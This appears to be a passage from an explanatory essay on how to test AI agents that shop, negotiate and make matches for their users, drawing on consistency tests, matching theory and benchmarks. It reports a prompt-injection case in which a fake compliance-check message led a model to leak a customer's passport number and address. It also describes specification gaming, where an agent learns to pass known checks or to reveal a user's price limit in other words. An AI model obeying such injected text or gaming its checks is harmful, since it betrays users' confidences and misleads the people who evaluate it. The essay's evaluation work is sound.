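To test a longer record, a program compares each basket x that the agent bought at prices p with every other basket y in the record. If y would have cost no more than x at those prices (p·y ≤ p·x), the agent could have afforded y, so the program draws an arrow from x to y. A contradiction is a loop of arrows in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket chosen over it. A loop can include more than two baskets, for example if the agent chose A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967,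 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some fixed set of preferences, with more always better, could have produced a record if and only if the record has no such loops.

The agent isn't always at fault for a contradiction, since Cara may have had plenty of coffee left in week 2 or changed her mind. The tester can rule out both explanations by giving the agent both choices in separate sessions, with the same instructions and an empty cupboard.

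A pass can also mean very little. Suppose an agent ignores Cara and splits the 10 at random each week. With these prices, it contradicts itself only if it spends more than two-thirds of the money on the more expensive drink in both weeks. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the random agent passes 89% of the time. Its chance of passing every time falls below 5% only after 26 separate pairs of choices like this one. A tester should therefore calculate how often a random buyer would pass before relying on an agent's clean record.

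The more serious weakness is that an agent can pass the test while ignoring the user's preferences, however many choices the tester collects. Suppose Cara drinks only tea, but her agent always spends its whole budget on coffee. It buys 5 coffees in week 1 and 10 in week 2. Ten coffees would have cost 20 in week 1, twice its budget, so the two choices don't contradict each other. The agent would keep passing for years if it never bought tea.

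Real agents can have consistent preferences that match their user's only loosely. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the company each talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books for them. Each employee and their agent also ranked the same ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A ranking is always consistent, so an agent that always followed its own would pass every consistency test while choosing the wrong book in 39% of pairs. Anthropic calls the 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but a user who cared about the result would want to see the agent's ranking before it traded.

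### Conduct in the log

The last substitute is to search the log for breaches of duty without judging the quality of the choice. Liu's benchmark, introduced in the first section, combines such checks with a test of the outcome. Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success only if the agent committed no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, and either reached a deal within its mandate or made no deal when none was possible.

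The benchmark has 252 situations and seven ways for the other side to behave in each, which makes 1,764 scenarios. Liu used 1,435 of them for the final test and compared the models with several simple programs.

| Agent | Reached a deal | Faithful success | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 82% | 92% | 70% |
| The same program, but it states its limit | 60% | 0% | 0% |
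| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82% | 75% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 38% | 12% |
| Program that never concedes | 3% | 13% | 2% |
| Program that takes the first offer | 100% | 0% | Below zero |

The careful program shares useful evidence, asks for approval when it should, and complains to a higher level when the other side claims it has made its final offer. Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the benchmark builds its scenarios, so it shows what is possible more than what a user should expect. The best model closed as many deals as this program but won less than half as much of the available gain.

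Checks of conduct also fall short here. An agent that gets approval and accepts the user's worst acceptable price, without giving anything away, counts as a faithful success even though it has won 0% of the available gain. Users need both measures, faithful success and the share of the gain won, which Liu reports separately.

Each situation appears with all seven tactics, so the benchmark can also compare runs that differ only in the other side's behaviour. Four of the tactics change only the wording and keep the same schedule of offers as the cooperative version. The most effective was prompt injection, in which a message contains text written to look like an instruction to the agent. It raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. In one case, a message disguised as an automated compliance check asked for a customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B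 sent both. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference.

That last result seems to conflict with the shopping experiments, where a single sentence could change what an agent bought. The tasks and models were different, but the instructions may also explain part of the conflict. Liu's agents had exact thresholds for what they could accept, while Cherep and colleagues' agents mostly had no stated preferences. A seller probably has the most influence over choices that the user's instructions don't cover.

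Blocking software, which the section on budgets recommends for payments, solves only part of the problem here. Liu used a program to stop one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from taking binding steps without authority. Unauthorised agreements almost disappeared, but the model revealed as much confidential information as before because the program didn't read its messages.

### Worse deals that users didn't notice

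Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that judging a result by whether it seems fair is unreliable, though a user might reasonably prefer this to the tests above, which all take some effort.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting them, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

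Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. Two runs used Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Pairing the runs allows a comparison between models while each user's preferences stay the same.

For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

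The users' own ratings barely reflected this. On a seven-point scale, where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. An average near the middle doesn't show that individual deals were fair, since deals that were unfair to buyers could cancel out deals that were unfair to sellers. Users were also slightly more satisfied with deals by Opus agents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

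The most direct comparison comes from 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. They ranked the results of every run, and 17 preferred their Opus run while 11 preferred their Haiku run, a split that could easily happen by chance. With only 28 people, the test would detect a real preference for Opus among 70% of users only about half the time. It therefore seems likely that many people can't spot a worse deal, but the experiment is too small to show that hardly anyone can. Spotting one would be even harder outside an experiment, where a user has no second result for comparison.

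Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In the later book market, Anthropic again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *Agentic Interactions* gives more weight to the person behind the agent. It finds that people differ considerably in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their aims. It also finds that people's gender and personality help explain the results, even though the agents don't have access to this information.

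The participants in Project Deal may have been unusually easy to please, because they were volunteers from the company that makes the models and were trading with colleagues. Nearly half said they would pay for such a service. One participant learned at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

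## When every check passes and the user is still badly served

Ana ranked South first without knowing that the journey there takes 70 minutes each way. North is 15 minutes from her home, and she would have ranked it first if she had known this. Her agent submitted her list exactly as she gave it. Applicant-proposing deferred acceptance then placed Ana at South, and Ben and Cara at North.

Every check passes. The agents kept to the limits and submitted the lists in their specifications, and the outcome is stable on those lists. Ana has the post she said she wanted most. But on her actual preferences, meaning what she would choose if informed, she prefers North to that post. North ranks her above Ben, so she and North are a blocking pair. This is a false pass, where every check succeeds although the agent has not served the principal's actual preferences.

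On Ana's actual list, the only stable outcome has Ana and Cara at North and Ben at South. Ana and both clinics would prefer it, so only Ben gained from her mistake. Replacing the agents with reference agents wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would follow the same lists.

### Mistaken or changed preferences

Mistakes like Ana's also happen in real markets. Narita (2015), in *Match or Mismatch*, studied high-school admissions in New York for 2004–5. In the first round, 91,289 families ranked schools, and any family unhappy with the result could reapply about five months later. About 7% reapplied, and 71% of those asked for a school they had originally ranked below the one they got, or hadn't ranked at all.

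About 80% of the reversals came from families that had listed 11 or fewer schools on their first list, which had room for 12. A family that filled all 12 places might have left a school off for tactical reasons, but these families had nothing to gain by leaving out or demoting a school they preferred. Narita concludes that their preferences had really changed.

Most families that reapplied said they had learned something new about the schools or about what they wanted. Many hadn't realised how far away their school was or how unpleasant the journey would be. The schools these families named the second time were more than 20% closer to home and no worse academically.

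The 7% probably understates how many families changed their minds. Reapplying required a paper form with a written reason, and only 21% of attempts succeeded. Using a statistical model that allows for that effort, Narita estimates that most families would have got a different school if they had ranked schools knowing what they knew later. The average loss was equivalent to more than a mile of extra travel every school day. These estimates depend on assumptions about why families didn't reapply, whereas the count of reversals comes directly from the forms.

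The specification can record what the user knew when they gave each ranking, which makes this kind of error easier to find. If Ana's entry had been "South over North, journey times not shown," anyone who read it before the agent acted could have noticed that she ranked the two without seeing the journey times.

### Lists the user had already distorted

Users sometimes know what they want but tell the agent something else. Suppose Ana's original list was right, but Ben assumes that North will reject him and tells his agent he prefers South. South then takes Ben and rejects Ana, who goes to North. If Ben had given his true list, he would have got North.

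Comparing the submitted list with the specification can't reveal this mistake, because both contain the same distortion. The stability test wouldn't reveal it even if the checker knew Ben's true list, because North prefers both people it hired over Ben. The checker would have to do a rerun with his true list to see what he lost.

Some markets encourage this habit by capping the length of applicants' lists. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) explains that a cap leads applicants to drop places where they have little chance, even if the procedure would otherwise be strategy-proof. The habit can also appear without a cap. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), over 23% of participants misreported their preferences in a matching task days after going through the real match, which uses the same mechanism.

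To detect a tactical list, the agent can ask a question that sets aside the user's chances, such as "If both clinics offered you a post tomorrow, which would you take?" An answer that contradicts the list suggests that Ben was guessing at his chances. If the form limits the number of choices, a list that fills every space is also worth checking.

### How small an error can upset a stable outcome

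Ana swapped two neighbouring entries in her ranking, which is the smallest possible ranking error. In *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings*, Boehmer and Boehmer (2024) measured how well stable matchings withstand such swaps, using 544 artificial markets with 50 participants on each side and one partner each. In almost all of them, one well-chosen swap could make the deferred-acceptance outcome unstable.

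Most real errors aren't chosen to do damage, so the researchers also tried random swaps. In most markets, the chance that the matching stayed stable fell below half after an average of about 1.2 to 1.8 swaps per list. That is few swaps for a list of 50 names, and most don't involve the person's partner, but they add up to 120 to 180 errors across the market, and a single blocking pair makes a matching unstable.

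Individual matches were much more robust. Boehmer and Boehmer count a pair as stable if it appears in at least one stable matching. In 422 of the 544 markets, it took on average more than about 49 random swaps per list before a pair's chance of being stable fell below half. So a few mistaken lists can make the whole outcome unstable while most people still have a partner they could have in some stable outcome.

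*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes a more reassuring result by Artemov and colleagues. Their model allows applicants to make mistakes that barely affect their own outcomes. As the market grows, almost all students still end up at their favourite school among those that would take them. This is consistent with the results for random swaps, which affect important and unimportant entries alike. Leaving out a school that would have rejected the student anyway doesn't change where they end up, but Ana's mistake left her much worse off, and she had no way of knowing it.

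These swaps also show which parts of a list to double-check. The lists in the clinic example have nine pairs of neighbouring entries, and three of the nine possible swaps would overturn the outcome with Ana at South.

| Swap | New blocking pair |
|---|---|
| Ana puts North above South | Ana and North |
| Ben puts South above North | Ben and South |
| North puts Dev above Ben | Dev and North |

Swapping Cara's two entries wouldn't matter, because South prefers Ana to her. The other stable outcome, with Ana at North and Ben at South, has only two such weak points, both in the clinics' lists, so Ana's mistake wouldn't have made it unstable.

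In Boehmer and Boehmer's markets, a score based on how many swaps each pair needed to become blocking predicted robustness very well (correlation −0.965). The stable matching with the lowest total of ranks over both sides was often more robust than the one from deferred acceptance. This is also true of the clinics, where the more robust outcome has a total of 9 and the other has 10. However, Boehmer and Boehmer used only complete, artificial lists, so it is unclear how fragile a real market with short lists would be.

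### Rankings that hide how much a difference matters

Suppose both clinics offer Ana a job, and North offers 6,000 a year more. Her agent accepts South because her list puts it first. We can't tell from her list whether she would have preferred the extra money.

The agent can find out by asking whether she would still choose South if North paid 2,000 more, or 6,000 more. Two or three such questions give a rough range for the amount that would change her mind. That is often enough, because the agent only needs to know whether the current offer falls above or below that range. The checker can then test the agent's choice against it. If nobody asked, the checker should record the choice as undetermined whenever the offers differ in something the ranking didn't cover.

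### Stability and welfare

A stable outcome protects against joint defection, in which two participants abandon their assigned partners to deal with each other, but stability doesn't measure how well off people are.

The clinic example shows the difference if North has only one post and Ana's original list is right. Deferred acceptance then puts Ana at North and Ben at South, their second choices. If they swapped posts, both would get their first choice and no other applicant would be worse off, but Cara and North would become a blocking pair.

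*Strategy-Proofness Versus Efficiency* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) measured this conflict in the New York school match, using the rankings of about 78,700 eighth-graders who applied in 2006–7. The paper started from a stable matching that was as good for students as a stable matching can be, then let students trade places. On average, about 4,300 students (5.5%) moved to a school they had ranked higher, and none moved to a lower one.

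These trades also created blocking pairs involving about 34,900 students, or 44% of the total. None of these students was worse off than before, but each preferred another school that had now admitted someone with a weaker claim. More than 90% of the blocking pairs involved a type of school programme that ranks its applicants, so the school would also have had a reason to admit the student outside the match.

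Whether the better places would be worth this depends on how schools would react. New York's system before 2003 was unstable, and schools held back places to fill later. Under the new system, many popular schools declared more places. Townsend Harris, for example, was assigned 216 students in 2003–4 and 346 in 2006–7. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that stability may have contributed, though they can't separate it from other causes. If schools started holding back places again, some of the 4,300 students might lose what they had gained.

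About 1,500 more students could have gone to schools they preferred without any loss of stability, because the city's lottery for breaking ties between students kept some of them out unnecessarily. But Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof procedure can improve on deferred acceptance in this way, so the city could have made these improvements only by giving students a reason to misreport their preferences. *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms* (2024) cautions against treating this group, about 2% of students, as a measure of the full loss of efficiency.

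In other markets, requiring stability disadvantages very few students by this measure. For Boston's elementary schools in the same year, dropping the requirement would have helped an average of 0.26 students.

Bertsimas and Gao (2025), in *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?*, seem to find the opposite in a simulated Boston match. Allowing 5% of blocking pairs cut students' average travel distance by more than 20% in the best case. The two studies define an improvement differently. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues count only trades that move no student to a lower-ranked school, while Bertsimas and Gao's method can place a student at a lower-ranked school to shorten journeys, which also saves the district money. Whether families would welcome that depends on how much they mind travelling, which their rankings don't show. Narita's evidence suggests that some would mind more than they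 expected.

### Wishes that no ranking of outcomes contains

An agent could get Ana the post she wants by telling the clinic about her health, pestering its receptionist every morning or spreading rumours about Ben. Her list ranks clinics but doesn't say how she wants to get into them. Some of her wishes about how the agent behaves can become hard limits, which a program or a judge can check in the log. The agent can learn these wishes by asking her, "What would you be embarrassed to learn I had done to get this?"

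Privacy is harder, because an agent can reveal a lot about its user without breaking any rule. When Alavi and Nozari had agents shop for headphones, how each agent shopped revealed roughly what its user would pay. They argue that such leaks result from good delegation, because an agent that represents its user more faithfully also reveals more about them.

A tester can repeat Alavi and Nozari's experiment by checking whether a second model's budget estimates for many users track their real budgets. The fixes they propose, such as rotating the profiles that agents shop under, all sacrifice some personalisation, so the user has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better choice of headphones.

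### Conditions too obvious to state

Cara has a dog but didn't mention it when she asked her agent to find a flat. A flat that bans pets can satisfy every condition in her specification, even if her calendar lists a vet appointment.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents notice conditions that a user leaves unstated. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. Almost anyone who gave that instruction would expect the agent to spare current projects and files that have no backup. A language model simulates the user's apps and files, which the agent can inspect to discover these conditions before it acts. A program can't easily judge every way an agent might do the task, so another model checks the agent's actions against specific criteria, such as whether it looked for a backup before deleting anything.

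The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this doesn't mean that it would fail half of ordinary requests. The judge was a version of GPT-5.2 and might have favoured a closely related model, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that it had high agreement with human reviewers.

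Their way of choosing conditions could also help testers decide which implicit conditions belong in a specification. Two independent experts had to agree that users would expect each condition and that the agent could discover it. To test for more personal expectations, a tester can put a clue, such as a vet appointment, in the user's files and see whether the agent asks about pets before it recommends a flat.

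### Agents tuned to the check

An agent can also pass a check because its developer trained it to pass that check. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter connect their work to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a stated goal in a way that violates what people intended.

Cara's specification measures her journey for an arrival at 8:30 on a weekday. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of similar requests and rewards it whenever the check passes. Even if nobody intended it, the agent might learn to prefer flats near a station with one fast train that arrives at 8:25 and an hour's journey on every other train, because those flats would have scored well in training. Similarly, if training penalised an agent only when a program found its user's limit next to words like "lowest", the agent might learn to reveal the limit in other words.

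To detect tuning, the tester needs some checks that the developer hasn't seen. For Cara, these could measure the journey at 7:45 and 9:00 as well. An agent that does much better on the known checks than on the hidden ones has probably been tuned to the known ones. The tester also has to replace the hidden checks from time to time, because they stop being hidden once developers use the results to adjust the agent.

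### The dispute over preferences

So far, we have assumed that Ana has actual preferences and that a good agent would satisfy them. Philosophers and psychologists have challenged both assumptions.

In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to using one ranking to describe a person's choices, interests and view of what they should do. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when somebody else's suffering upsets you, so helping them also makes you feel better. Commitment is choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative, for example because you think it is right.

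Suppose Ana turns down the North post so that Ben, who has a sick parent nearby, can have it. An agent that learned from her choice might conclude that she dislikes North and avoid it in future. Her choice alone can't correct the agent, because she would make the same choice if she disliked North. Sen suggested that people also have rankings of their rankings, such as a wish to act less selfishly than they do. A specification could include such a wish only if somebody asked about it.

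In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared how people chose between two bets with how they priced them. One offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the answer depends partly on how someone asks. So until Ana's agent raises the question, there may be no fact about how much travel time South is worth to her. A checker can test for this by asking her once for a number of minutes and once for a choice between two specific jobs. If the answers conflict, it should treat the question as undetermined.

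*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should follow the norms appropriate to that role, rather than the person's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. The paper adds that existing training methods already work partly in this way, because raters usually judge whether a model's answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally would want them. By this standard, Ana's agent did badly even though it followed her list, because a good assistant would have mentioned the 70-minute journey.

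The main reply is that stated preferences protect users from paternalism. Someone other than Ana would probably define what makes an assistant good. An agent that could override her list for her own good might send her to North because it treated long journeys as unhealthy, even if she looked forward to reading on the train. Ana can check whether her agent followed her list, but she can't easily check whether it followed its own estimate of her interests. This matters even more if the company behind the agent earns money from some of the options.

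Much of this disagreement disappears if the norms of the role determine what the agent must tell and ask the user, and the user still makes the decision. Both sides could accept that Ana's agent should have told her about the journey. The duties that Liu takes from agency law, such as keeping confidences, are also norms of a role and apply even if the user never mentions them. The two sides still disagree about what to do when an informed user wants something that the agent considers a mistake. Following the user's wishes seems safer in that case, at least within the law, because the user bears the consequences of a wrong override and may never find out about it.

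### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with every kind of false pass.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm important contrasts before acting | A few questions | Things the user can learn only from experience |
| Test the agent on held-out choices | Many extra choices for the user | Mistakes in the user's own beliefs |
| Ask again after delivery | A way to undo the result | Users who have become attached to the result or don't bother to complain |
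| Hand uncertain cases back | Interruptions | Cases in which the user was confident but wrong |

Confirming contrasts takes little effort if the checker can identify the ones that matter, which are only three of the nine in the clinic example. Boehmer and Boehmer suggest that the organisers of a market with a fragile matching should check whether they recorded preferences correctly, or help people reconsider them. Their experiments show only that near-blocking pairs predict fragility, and don't test whether asking people improves the result. An individual user's agent can't calculate these pairs without the other side's preference lists, but it can still ask about the user's top two options.

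The agent's question has to include new information. If it only asked Ana whether she was sure about South, she would say yes. It should ask whether she still prefers South, given a journey of 70 minutes instead of 15. Even that may not be enough, because Narita's data fit either of two explanations, that families didn't know how far away a school was or that they didn't know how much they would mind the distance. Telling Ana the journey time helps if she didn't know the distance, but to learn how much she would mind it, she would probably have to try the journey one morning.

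Testing with held-out choices means that the user makes some decisions the agent never sees, and the tester checks whether the agent would have decided the same way. A useful test needs more choices than most users would want to make. With 20 choices between two options, an agent that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. But an agent that is right 61% of the time, like those in Anthropic's book market, would pass only about 15% of the time. This remedy also wouldn't have helped Ana, who would have chosen South every time until she learned about the journey.

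Asking again after delivery has the best real-world evidence, because the families in Narita's study changed their choices when they had a second chance. Narita also estimates that handling reapplications with a central algorithm would more than double the gains from the city's case-by-case process. But the estimates also suggest that families tend to like a school more once they have been assigned to it, so a satisfied answer may partly reflect attachment. Naming an alternative that was available and asking whether the user would exchange the result for it is a better test. This is easy for headphones with free returns, but it may come too late for a job, because Ben has already signed for the post that Ana would want.

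Handing a case back works best when the specification has a gap that a program can recognise, such as a higher salary that Ana's ranking doesn't cover. Relying on the model to notice the gap is riskier. Hosseini and colleagues also tried ending questions with "if known", but an explicit "not enough information" option produced larger gains. A model that overuses that option, as some did, would interrupt users with questions they had already answered. Ana's list gave a clear but wrong answer on North and South, so her agent would have had no reason to hand that decision back.

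For a decision as important as a job, it makes sense to ask users to confirm their top two options, with the relevant facts beside them, even when their list seems clear. Ana would have had to answer one question, and Ben would have lost his first choice, the post at North, which he got only because nobody asked her.
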